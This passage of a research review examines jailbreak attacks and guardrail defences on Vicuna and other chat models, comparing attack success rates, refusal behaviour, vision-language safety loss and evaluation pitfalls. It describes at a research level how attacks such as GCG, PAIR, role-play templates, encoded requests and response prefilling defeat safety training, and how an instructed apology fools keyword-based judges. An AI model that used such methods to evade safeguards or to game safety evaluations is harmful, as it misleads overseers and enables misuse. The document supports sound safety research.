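| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 8.9 points (38%) | 41.1% | 21.2 points (34%) | 4 / 8 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 7.4 points (31%) | 34.3% | 28.0 points (45%) | 8 / 7 |
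| GradSafe | 22.4% | 1.3 points (5%) | 63.9% | −1.6 points (−3%) | 9 / 13 |
| Llama Guard, on prompts | 22.7% | 1.0 point (4%) | 50.6% | 11.7 points (19%) | 11 / 10 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | −6.6 points (−28%) | 53.7% | 8.6 points (14%) | 13 / 11 |

The paper prints 64.9 per cent as the average for undefended Vicuna, but the nine results it is based on average 62.3. Using the printed figure would make every reduction on Vicuna 2.6 points larger and turn GradSafe's small increase into a small reduction, but the ranks would stay the same.

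Whether Gradient Cuff works better on Vicuna or Llama 3 depends on the measure. In percentage points, it helps Vicuna more than twice as much, but its relative reduction is slightly smaller on Vicuna, where four other guardrails, including Prompt Guard, overtake it. A paper that tested only Vicuna could report a 21-point cut without revealing that the method works comparatively better on a model with stronger refusals.

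Gradient Cuff cut the success rate of the multi-turn attack X-Teaming on Llama 3 from 91 to 64 per cent, while nearly all the other guardrails left it above 85 per cent. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff only cut the rate from 96 to 93 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute its weaker performance on Vicuna to its dependence on the target model's internal representations and alignment, and they give the same explanation for GradSafe. On average, GradSafe let through 99.5 per cent of attack prompts on Vicuna, compared with 64.0 per cent on Llama 3.

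The exact ranks on Llama 3 are somewhat uncertain, because eight guardrails scored between 13.5 and 16.3 per cent and some of the attacks generate new prompts on every run. The success rate of one such attack, TAP, a branching version of PAIR, rose on Vicuna from 53 to 83 per cent when a filter was added, even though the filter blocked none of its prompts. This suggests large random variation or an error in the undefended figure. A change that large in one attack's success rate shifts a nine-attack average by more than three points, enough to reorder most of the leading group on Llama 3. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff is almost seven points behind the next guardrail, so its lower rank there is more reliable.

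SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate on Llama 3 and lowered it on Vicuna, but the increase on Llama 3 came entirely from one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack. With SmoothLLM, ActorAttack's success rate rose from 22.7 to 89.3 per cent on Llama 3 and from 23.8 to 87.7 per cent on Vicuna. Across the other eight attacks, the average fell slightly on Llama 3, from 23.8 to 23.0 per cent, and substantially on Vicuna, from 67.1 to 49.4 per cent. ActorAttack's success rate rose by a similar amount on both models, but only on Vicuna had the other attacks succeeded often enough for their decline to outweigh that rise.

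### Defences that depend on the target's refusals

Gradient Cuff's two steps explain why its performance suffers on Vicuna. The method defines a refusal loss, $\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the target refuses the prompt $x$, and estimates it by sampling several answers. It first blocks the prompt if most of those answers are refusals. Otherwise, it makes small random changes to the prompt's numerical representation and estimates how steeply $\phi$ changes. Jailbreak prompts tend to have a steeper slope than harmless ones, so the method blocks prompts whose slope exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using harmless requests.

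Both steps work only if the target sometimes refuses. If a model answers a prompt and every slightly altered copy of it, $\phi$ stays at 1, the estimated slope is zero, and neither step blocks the prompt.

The paper that introduced the method is one of the early defence papers to report both models. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, tested what they call "two aligned LLMs", Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5, against six attacks. They recorded how often each defended model refused attack prompts and harmless requests:

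| Defence | Llama 2 Chat: attacks refused | Llama 2 Chat: harmless refused | Vicuna: attacks refused | Vicuna: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, first step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Gradient Cuff, both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 82.0% | 13.4% | 47.2% | 3.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 95.5% | 8.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% |

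The first step relies only on the target's own refusals, and its score falls by 40 points on Vicuna. Measuring the slope makes up for much of this, adding 45 points on Vicuna and 19 on Llama 2 Chat. Gradient Cuff beats Llama Guard comfortably on Llama 2 Chat but is slightly behind it on Vicuna. The comparison between the two models isn't perfectly controlled, because several attacks produced different prompts for each. Hu and colleagues say this is why even Llama Guard, a separate classifier, has different results on the two targets.

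The safety reminder also does much worse on Vicuna, which is unsurprising because it asks a model to behave responsibly without training it to. SafeDecoding steers the target model's answers using a copy of that model fine-tuned on refusals. With it, Vicuna scores 88 per cent, the highest of these defences on that model, but also refuses 28 per cent of harmless requests. The earlier fine-tuning experiments suggest that refusals are easy to add to Vicuna, but the ones SafeDecoding added were poorly targeted.

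Gradient Cuff also looked weaker on Vicuna than on Llama 2 Chat against an attacker who takes the defence into account. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR in this way, the defended Vicuna's refusal rate fell from 69.4 to 35.6 per cent, while Llama 2 Chat's hardly changed, going from 77.0 to 77.8 per cent.

SmoothLLM depends on refusals less obviously. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG suffixes stop working after small changes to their characters. Their defence randomly alters several copies of the whole prompt, sends each to the target and checks which answers look like jailbreaks. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Suppose that each altered copy has a probability $p$ of obtaining a harmful answer. With $N$ copies, the defence fails with probability

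$$\sum_{t > N/2} \binom{N}{t} p^t (1-p)^{N-t}$$

If SmoothLLM makes ten altered copies of a prompt, and each independently has a probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer, the chance that more than half do is about 0.6 per cent when $p$ is 20 per cent, but 63 per cent when $p$ is 60 per cent. Voting therefore helps only if the target usually refuses once the changes have broken the attack. Vicuna refuses most blunt AdvBench requests, so SmoothLLM can work well on it against GCG. Breaking the suffix would achieve little on a model that answered those requests without any attack.

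With two copies and 10 per cent of the characters replaced, GCG's success rate fell from 98.0 to 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and from 52.0 to 3.1 per cent on Llama 2 Chat. Vicuna had the larger drop in percentage points (84 against 49), but Llama 2 Chat had the larger relative reduction (94 per cent against 86). With more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1 per cent on both models. Robey and colleagues describe this as roughly a 100-fold reduction for Vicuna and a 50-fold reduction for Llama 2 Chat. Since both rates ended near zero, the difference between these factors mainly reflects the models' different starting rates.

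Testing defences like SmoothLLM only against GCG overstates how well they work, whichever model they protect. PAIR rewords the whole request instead of adding a fragile suffix as GCG does, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna.

Researchers can exclude the effect of a model's existing safety training by testing a rule that no developer trained for. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses the rule that a model must never write the word "purple". On questions that invited the word, Vicuna 7B avoided it 10.9 per cent of the time without a defence, and Llama 2 7B Chat 15.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers raised both rates to 100 per cent, but GCG suffixes cut them to 3.5 per cent for Vicuna and 0.0 per cent for Llama 2 Chat. Kim and colleagues then trained the models against such suffixes.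 This worked until they searched for new ones, which cut the rates to 0.0 per cent for Vicuna and 7.7 per cent for Llama 2 Chat.

These defences failed on both Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, so Vicuna's weak refusals don't explain the failure. The results differed slightly, since Llama 2 Chat resisted the final attack until the researchers removed its chat formatting during the search. The test uses a banned word, which is much easier to define than harm, so it measures only how well a defence enforces a rule.

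### Image-reading models built on Vicuna

Vicuna is also part of LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model. Its developers connected an image encoder to Vicuna v1.5 through an adapter that converts image features into input for the language model. They trained the adapter first, then fine-tuned the language model on conversations about images. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* that the training data also included ShareGPT conversations, but that as far as they know nobody collected refusals of malicious requests for it. LLaVA 1.5 therefore had no dedicated safety training at either stage.

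When LLaVA answers a harmful request that comes with an image, the image may not be the reason. Let $A_0$ be the language model's attack success rate before visual training, $A_1$ the rate for the finished model on the same requests without an image, and $A_2$ its rate with an image. Then

$$A_2 = A_0 + (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1)$$

Only the last bracket measures what the image adds. $A_0$ is the weakness LLaVA inherited from Vicuna, and the first bracket is the change caused by visual training.

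Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared LLaVA 1.5 13B with Vicuna 13B on 40 questions about prohibited subjects, both alone and combined with four jailbreak prompts, and labelled the answers by hand. LLaVA gave more harmful answers in both conditions. The paper reports an increase of 27.5 percentage points with the jailbreak prompts and 6 without them, but it may have swapped the two figures, because 27.5% of the 40 plain questions is exactly 11, while 6% is not a whole number. Two other vision-language models also did worse than the language models they were built on.

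The increase shows that Vicuna's own weakness can't explain everything, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of images, because LLaVA always received an image. With a jailbreak prompt, a blank white image led to more harmful answers than a relevant picture did, so the picture's content can't have been essential. However, even a blank image gives the language model a kind of input that Vicuna never received.

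Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, came closer to separating the causes by training Llama 2 7B Chat on LLaVA's data. They first removed examples that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe. The attack success rate on text-only tests still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent, so visual training alone accounted for 44 points. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused also fell, from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent, so some of the lost refusals were unnecessary.

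The adapted Llama 2 Chat had an attack success rate of 54.4 per cent on text and 96.2 per cent on tests with images. The image tests contain different requests, so the increase does not measure the effect of adding images. Lee and colleagues gave the same visual training to Tulu 2, a model of the same design that had only supervised fine-tuning, and its rates were 64.7 per cent on text and 95.4 per cent with images. Starting from a safety-trained model gave a modest advantage on text and none on the image tests, although scores this close to 100 per cent could hide one.

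These results make it unlikely that LLaVA's vulnerability comes only from its use of Vicuna. A developer who had chosen Llama 2 Chat and otherwise followed the same recipe would probably have lost much of that model's safety training anyway. The results also suggest that some of what people call an image vulnerability is damage to the language model, which appears even when there's no image.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, disagree and blame the image input. They plotted the internal representations of safe and unsafe instructions in three LLaVA models, one of them built on Vicuna 7B. The original language models separated the two groups clearly, and the visually trained models mostly did too when given only text. When an image was added, the groups overlapped.

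This doesn't contradict the rise that Lee and colleagues measured. A model can still represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing them, and the plots show only the representations. The behavioural results are stronger evidence on whether visual training damages refusals. But the plots give a reason to think that images cause further harm, and the text-only results can't rule that out.

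Guo and colleagues also report attack success rates for LLaVA models built on different language models. On VLGuard, a set of image-based tests, the rate was 81.7 per cent with Vicuna 13B, 75.0 with Mistral 7B and 79.6 with Llama 3 8B. The Vicuna version also had the highest rate on the other three benchmarks, by 3 to 43 points. But LLaVA's developers changed the training recipe before building the Mistral and Llama 3 versions, so the language model may not explain the gaps.

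Defence scores on LLaVA have the same problem as those on Vicuna, but worse. Fine-tuning LLaVA 1.5 13B with added safety examples cut its attack success rate from 92.9 to 0 per cent on FigStep, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions into images as text. In another study, a defensive system prompt cut the rate from 70.5 to 10.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues measured 53.2 per cent with no defence, so the room for improvement on the same model and benchmark varied by 40 points between set-ups. Both kinds of defence also made models refuse many harmless requests, such as describing a safe picture.

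A fake defence can score well when keyword matching is used to detect refusals. Guo and colleagues instructed three vision-language models, including a LLaVA 1.5 model, to apologise after answering each question. Keyword matching counted the apologies as refusals, so the attack success rate on FigStep fell almost to zero.

Researchers could measure how much of LLaVA's vulnerability comes from Vicuna by giving identical visual training to Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Llama 2 7B Chat, which have the same base model and size. They would need to test both models on the same requests before training, then again afterwards with no image, a blank image and a relevant image. Fine-tuning another copy of each on a similar amount of harmless text would show whether learning to read images does more damage than fine-tuning in general. The choice of Vicuna would matter little if the two image-reading models ended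 up equally vulnerable, but if Llama 2 Chat kept a clear advantage, part of the weakness now attributed to images would come from Vicuna.

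## What a result on Vicuna shows about aligned models in general

Researchers who report that an attack works on Vicuna often want to say something about aligned models as a class. With every step written out, the argument is:

1. The attack works on Vicuna.
2. Vicuna is an aligned model.
3. Aligned models are alike in whatever the attack exploits.
4. Therefore, aligned models are vulnerable to the attack.

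An experiment can settle whether the attack works on Vicuna, provided the researchers use a reliable judge and account for requests that Vicuna would have answered without the attack. It is harder to defend the claims that Vicuna is aligned and that aligned models are alike.

### When attacks fail on Vicuna

Researchers can also take an attack's failure on Vicuna as evidence that aligned models are robust. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two older text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna. The attacker could alter up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the model then produced chosen toxic text. When the altered tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna and GBDA 1 per cent. On GPT-2, an old model with no alignment training, the rates were 84 and 16 per cent.

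Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were weak. They used brute force to construct test cases on GPT-2 that were known to have a solution, then ran both attacks on them. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent and GBDA 3.1 per cent. Even with ten times as many tokens to alter, they solved only 30.6 and 9.5 per cent. An attack that misses most known solutions can't show that Vicuna has no weakness. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and GCG did a month later.

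*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, nevertheless cites this work as showing that aligned models "effectively counter a wide range" of attacks. Carlini and colleagues write something similar in their introduction, but then explain why it proves little. Their text experiments tried two attacks on only one aligned model, Vicuna.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

People use "aligned" in at least three senses. It can mean that a model follows instructions instead of merely continuing text, that it usually refuses blunt harmful requests, or that its developers trained it to refuse them.

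Vicuna follows instructions, and LMSYS gave it no dedicated safety training. Whether it usually refuses blunt requests depends on the test. It refused roughly four in five or more of HarmBench's standard requests. But MiniGPT-4, an image-reading model that contains an unmodified Vicuna 13B, did much worse in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave it 40 harmful instructions with a harmless picture, sampled ten answers to each and checked them by hand. With no attack, it complied 50.1 per cent of the time on violence and crime, 48.9 per cent on disinformation and 26.2 per cent on attacks on identity groups. The picture may have weakened some refusals.

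An argument becomes unreliable when the meaning of "aligned" changes partway through. Vicuna may count as aligned because it declines most blunt requests, while the conclusion is about assistants whose developers spent months on safety training.

Zou and colleagues define alignment narrowly in a footnote to their GCG paper, as "ensuring that these models do not generate harmful content". Llama 2 Chat fits this definition much better than Vicuna if it describes what developers try to do, though Vicuna's behavior also fits it on most direct requests for harmful content. The paper's broad claim doesn't depend on whether alignment refers to developers' aims or a model's behavior, because they also attacked Llama 2 Chat directly and tried their suffixes on commercial assistants.

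Several other papers call Vicuna "aligned". *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that exploits the difference between a base model and its aligned version. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests simple protections, and *ChatBug* (2024) examines weaknesses caused by the fixed format of chat prompts.

| Paper | Wording that covers Vicuna | Other models tested |
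|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | "aligned via fine-tuning to prevent toxic generations" | GPT-2 and LLaMA on text; four image-reading models, one labelled RLHF |
| Qi and colleagues | "an aligned LLM derived from LLaMA" | An image-reading model built on Llama 2 13B Chat |
| *Emulated Disalignment* | "safety-aligned version" of LLaMA | Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct, Beaver 7B |
| Hu and colleagues | "two aligned LLMs" | Llama 2 7B Chat |
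| *Baseline Defenses* | "Aligned Language Models" (title) | Falcon-Instruct, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT-Chat in the filter test |
| *ChatBug* | "Aligned LLMs" (title) | Seven others, including Llama 2 |

Carlini and colleagues use the most misleading wording, crediting LMSYS with a purpose it never claimed. Their results table lists Vicuna's training only as "Instruct". *Emulated Disalignment* is more careful, noting that Llama 2 Chat is the only one of its aligned models that developers explicitly optimised for safety. It counts the others as aligned because their fine-tuning data contained safety-related material. For Vicuna, that material consists of the ChatGPT refusals that users happened to post.

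Most of these papers also report results on a safety-trained model. Qi and colleagues' adversarial images raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8 to 67.2 per cent on MiniGPT-4, and from 9.2 to 52.3 per cent on a model built on Llama 2 Chat, which is safety-trained. The increase was larger on the second model, but visual training may already have damaged its refusals. Lee and colleagues found that training on similar data had this effect.

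The attack in *Emulated Disalignment* produced harmful answers in 32.0 per cent of cases on average with LLaMA and Vicuna, and in 37.0 per cent with Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The paper argues that the attack gets stronger as safety training improves. If so, testing it only on Vicuna would have understated the danger.

The filter test in *Baseline Defenses* did not include Llama 2 Chat, but the filter depends little on how readily a model refuses. It blocks prompts to which the model assigns very low probability, such as strings of apparent nonsense. One of the test's main findings was that the filter also blocked about one in ten harmless prompts, and that rate would be much the same for a model with stronger refusals.

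*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes Vicuna as "not significantly safety-aligned" and leaves it out of the main evaluation. In an appendix, a fixed prompt template jailbroke Vicuna 13B on every request. A fixed prompt never worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, but the full method, which adapts to the target, worked every time.

*Language Model Unalignment* (2023) takes a position in between. It says Vicuna has "shallow safety guardrails", which resist direct harmful questions but fail when the questions are reworded in simple ways. It counts guardrails as deep only if it is hard to find a systematic way around them. This definition is based on behaviour, so even a model with extensive safety training can lack deep guardrails.

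### How alike aligned models are

HarmBench provides the best early evidence on whether one model can represent others. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models (24 open and nine closed) and found that attack success rates were "highly stable within model families, but highly variable" between them.

The stability has limits, since Koala 7B complied with plain requests much more often than Koala 13B. Still, the pattern counts against generalising from any single family, whether Vicuna or Llama 2 Chat. Those two behave very differently despite sharing a base model, so a common base model doesn't make chatbots alike either.

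The finding also means that testing both sizes of Vicuna adds little. If attack success rates of models in the same family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ models from one family carry about as much information about models in general as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independently chosen ones. With two models and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.05. EasyJailbreak's averages show what such a pattern looks like. The two sizes of Vicuna differed by six percentage points and so did the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, but at each size the families were 46 points apart.

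Mazeika and colleagues also found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and that every model did badly against at least one attack. So there are two statements about vulnerability that sound alike, and HarmBench supports only one of them. Writing $m$ for a model and $a$ for an attack, they are

$$\forall m\,\exists a:\ a \text{ works on } m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists a\,\forall m:\ a \text{ works on } m$$

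HarmBench supports the claim that each model has some weakness, but it contradicts the claim that a single attack works on all models, at least for the attacks it included. A result from one attack on one target generalizes to other models only if something close to the second claim is true. An attack may come closer to working on all models by adapting to each target, as random search did on all four models in JailbreakBench.

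Newer model families still differ in how vulnerable they are to attack and in which defences work on them. *AlignTree* (2025) compares Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and reports higher attack success rates for undefended Qwen models than for Llama models. A simple classifier that detects refusals was the best defence on Llama but nearly useless on Qwen. Testing only on Llama would have given no warning of this drop in performance, which the paper describes as an abrupt collapse.

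Models can still share a particular weakness. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that recent models mostly withstood an attack that adds text to the end of the prompt, which raised success rates by only 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points. Controlling the beginning of the model's response raised them by 34.6 to 41.4 points. This fits the earlier finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The refusals Vicuna learned from ChatGPT conversations probably work the same way, so a result on Vicuna is more likely to generalise if the attack targets the start of the answer than if it uses a role-play template that happens to be missing from Vicuna's training data. Even then, researchers have to test safety-trained models to show that they share the weakness.

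### Evidence that doesn't involve Vicuna

Defenders can reply that the early papers' broad conclusion was true anyway. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 without using Vicuna. They started with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, which the companies had clearly meant their models to refuse. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with about 3 per cent of the requests and Claude with none.

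Wei and colleagues then tried 28 attacks and labelled the answers by hand. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. Counting any success among 28 attempts favours the attacker, but the best single attack still succeeded on 94 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and 84 per cent with Claude.

They also tested the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests, chosen because both models refused them when asked plainly. The best attack succeeded on 93 per cent of these requests with GPT-4 and 89 per cent with Claude. These rates need no baseline correction, and the researchers hadn't seen the requests while designing the attacks. This is strong evidence that extensive safety training did not prevent jailbreaks in 2023.

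The same study shows that a single attack can generalise badly. A popular role-play template succeeded on 97 per cent of the original requests with GPT-3.5, 75 per cent with GPT-4 and none with Claude. It appears to be the template that later worked on Vicuna in JailbreakBench but not on newer GPT models. In spring 2023, testing the template on Vicuna would have given a fair idea of how well it worked on OpenAI's models but a completely wrong idea of how well it worked on Anthropic's.

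Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their results table gives one variant a 9 per cent success rate. They think Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same templates, so it may have learned to refuse the role-play format rather than harmful content. Other attacks still worked on it.

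Some attacks only work well on more capable models. When Wei and colleagues disguised harmful requests with a standard text encoding, 34 per cent of them succeeded on GPT-4 and 38 per cent on Claude, but only 3 per cent on GPT-3.5, which usually failed to understand the message. A small model like Vicuna would presumably have failed to understand it too.

*Jailbroken* offers two explanations for these failures, and both give some support to the idea that aligned models are alike. The first is that training a model to be helpful and follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse. The second is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Vicuna has a version of both problems, though it learned to refuse by copying refusals rather than through safety training. But Wei and colleagues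 couldn't inspect the closed models, and they describe their confirmation of these explanations as indirect. They call for open replications of safety-trained models, but Vicuna isn't one because its training had no separate safety objective.

The reply therefore supports the general conclusion that safety-trained models were vulnerable in 2023, but it doesn't establish a particular attack's success rate or show that the attack would have worked on an assistant that nobody tested.

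### How current assistants fare

Leading assistants have become much harder to jailbreak since then, though not uniformly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of testing. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful subjects, in every system it tested, but said that experts needed increasingly long to find one for certain models and kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

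By July 2026, some companies' models were far harder to jailbreak than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

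These results show that the claim "aligned models are vulnerable" gives little information about a current product, although an attacker with more resources might still succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests also measure a company's safeguards as a whole, which can include external filters, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training.

Some safety-trained models also answer many hazardous requests without any attack. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 requests that call for specialist knowledge in fields such as chemistry, biology and pharmacology. DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that broke usage policies 84.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary sample of such requests, because Jiang and colleagues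 removed requests that none of three small open models answered harmfully.

Even so, the GPT-4.1 result is evidence that unreliable refusal is not peculiar to imitation models. Safety-trained models can refuse a blunt request about explosives and still answer one that identifies the substance by its chemical formula.

### Was Llama 2 Chat a better representative?

Llama 2 Chat is aligned in the strict sense, because Meta trained it to refuse harmful requests. An attack that works on it has overcome at least one serious attempt at safety training. HarmBench reports an average GCG success rate of 31.8 per cent for the 7B version and 30.2 per cent for the 13B, so there is evidence that automatically generated suffixes can defeat such training even without the results on Vicuna.

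But Llama 2 Chat was unusually resistant to attack. In HarmBench, its 7B and 13B versions had the lowest average attack success rates of all the open models. The third lowest belonged to R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically against GCG. A researcher who tested only Llama 2 Chat would have underestimated how vulnerable most open chatbots of the time were.

Its reputation for refusing harmless requests is partly deserved, and the measured rates depend heavily on the requests:

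| Harmless requests | Llama 2 7B Chat refused | Vicuna refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (Hu and colleagues, blocking a prompt if most answers are refusals) | 1.2% | 0.8% (7B) |
| Requests on the same topics as harmful ones (JailbreakBench) | More than 60% | 9% (13B) |
| Requests that only sound dangerous (Lee and colleagues) | 68.0% | Not tested |

In everyday use, then, Llama 2 Chat seldom refused without reason, but it tended to refuse harmless questions that were close to a dangerous subject. Its system prompt in JailbreakBench may also have made it more cautious.

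One way to separate caution from judgement is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones:

$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. On HarmBench's plain requests, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none and Vicuna 13B with 13.5 per cent. If every answer that didn't comply counts as a refusal, combining these results with JailbreakBench's harmless requests gives Llama 2 Chat a score below 40 points and Vicuna 77.5. This suggests that Llama 2 Chat's advantage on harmful requests came with many refusals of harmless ones. It doesn't establish that Vicuna had better judgement, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks and some of the harmless ones are borderline. The calculation also leaves out performance under attack, where Vicuna's refusals failed far more often.

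By 2026, some researchers considered Llama 2 Chat out of date as well. *Break Me If You Can* leaves both it and Vicuna out of the main results, on the grounds that Meta has deprecated Llama 2 Chat and that its alignment is weaker than that of current open models. The paper says both models had very high attack success rates under nearly all the methods tested.

Other recent results suggest more resistance to attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested a Llama 2 7B model that complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests when no attack was used. PAIR raised this to 11 per cent, persuasive rewording to only 2.2 per cent, and GCG to 58 per cent. The model apparently still resists some well-known attacks but is weak against suffixes that an attacker optimises for it. The two papers used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

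In 2023, Llama 2 Chat was a better choice than Vicuna for testing whether an attack could overcome dedicated safety training. It was no better for estimating how often an attack would succeed on an average assistant, and in EasyJailbreak the attacks' ranking on Llama 2 Chat was almost the reverse of their ranking on GPT-4.

### Which claims a Vicuna result can support

The safest claims to draw from a result on Vicuna are about what is possible. If an attack succeeds on Vicuna, a model can follow instructions and refuse most blunt harmful requests but still be vulnerable to that attack. One clear case is enough to refute the idea that copying ChatGPT's refusals makes a chatbot robust. To show that an attack can also defeat dedicated safety training, researchers need at least one success on a model with that training.

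An attack's success rate on Vicuna is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other models, because it was measured on one version of Vicuna with a particular system prompt, set of requests and judge. It also isn't an upper limit for safer models, since complicated prompts and encoded text sometimes work better on more capable targets.

Rankings of attacks on Vicuna sometimes carry over to other models. When Zou and colleagues tried to elicit exact harmful strings, GCG beat AutoPrompt by a wide margin on both Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. A gap this wide, with success rates well away from 100 per cent, is reasonable evidence that one attack is stronger than a closely related one. Small gaps near 100 per cent are almost no evidence, and rankings of very different attacks can reverse from one model to another.

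Vicuna can be useful for tracking trends in attacks because its published weights don't change. GBDA did badly on it in both Carlini and colleagues' tests and Zou and colleagues', while GCG succeeded on nearly every request in the latter. The two papers measured success differently, but since GBDA scored low in both, it's unlikely that GCG succeeded just because its test was easier. Because its weights are fixed, Vicuna can't show whether assistants are getting safer. AISI could report that jailbreaks were taking longer to find only because it had tested successive generations of models.

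Claims about causes need a comparison. An attack's success on Vicuna can't show that safety training failed, because Vicuna had no safety training. Comparing Vicuna v1.5 with Llama 2 Chat at the same size can show that fine-tuning affects robustness. But Meta's fine-tuning differed from LMSYS's in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

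## Choosing and reporting target models

Some researchers leave Vicuna out of their results because its refusals are weak, while others still test it beside newer models. Leaving it out keeps easy successes from raising an attack's average success rate, but it also loses a useful comparison, because Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat share a base model.

### Leaving Vicuna out

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested AttnGCG, their modified version of GCG, on seven open models. They kept Vicuna out of this main evaluation because it was "not specifically safety-aligned", but put its results in an appendix because so many papers use it. These are some of the attack success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

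| Model | GCG | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 47% | 51% |

GCG failed on at most three requests against Vicuna, which left AttnGCG little room to improve. There is even less room when success is judged by keyword matching, because every score is between 98 and 100 per cent.

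Over the seven main models, the average attack success rate rose from 64.3 per cent with GCG to 70.6 per cent with AttnGCG, a gain of 6.3 points. Including the two Vicuna models would have raised the averages to 71.7 and 76.8 per cent and cut the gain to 5.1 points. Both sets of averages are correct, but they depend heavily on which models are included.

Mistral stayed in the main evaluation even though it has almost the same ceiling effect as Vicuna, so sorting models by safety training doesn't reliably remove targets on which attacks are hard to tell apart. Checking how well the older attack does on each target would work better.

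In January 2026, *Break Me If You Can* excluded Vicuna 13B because it lacked safety training and Llama 2 7B Chat because it was outdated. Both were expected to inflate every method's average.

The paper's appendix gives little support for this in the case of Llama 2 Chat, on which three of the attacks succeeded only 9 to 14 per cent of the time. The main results include a version of Mistral 7B that the paper calls weakly aligned, and every attack succeeded on more than half of the requests to it. By the paper's own standard, there was less reason to include that model than Llama 2 Chat.

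### Studies that still include Vicuna

Other papers from 2025 kept Vicuna, some with better reasons than others. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) lists Vicuna 7B among "recent popular open-source models", although even v1.5 was 18 months old by then. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) tests Vicuna beside Llama 2 and Llama 3 as a model with "a different alignment process". That contrast is a sensible reason to include it, as long as readers know that LMSYS's process included no safety training.

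Wang, Ji and colleagues used Vicuna as a second target in their guardrail study to test whether their findings generalised. The results showed which guardrails depend on the target's own refusals. Nguyen and colleagues were still testing Vicuna in October 2026, with Llama 2 and Qwen3 for comparison.

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) reports attack success rates of 69.4 per cent for Vicuna, 71.3 per cent for Mistral 7B and 87.2 per cent for GPT-4. It suggests that Vicuna and Mistral did badly because they lacked robust safety training, but this can't explain why GPT-4 did worse. The prompts may have worked better on a model that follows complicated instructions well. If the test hadn't included a model that refuses weakly, readers could easily have blamed the whole 87.2 per cent on weak refusals in GPT-4.

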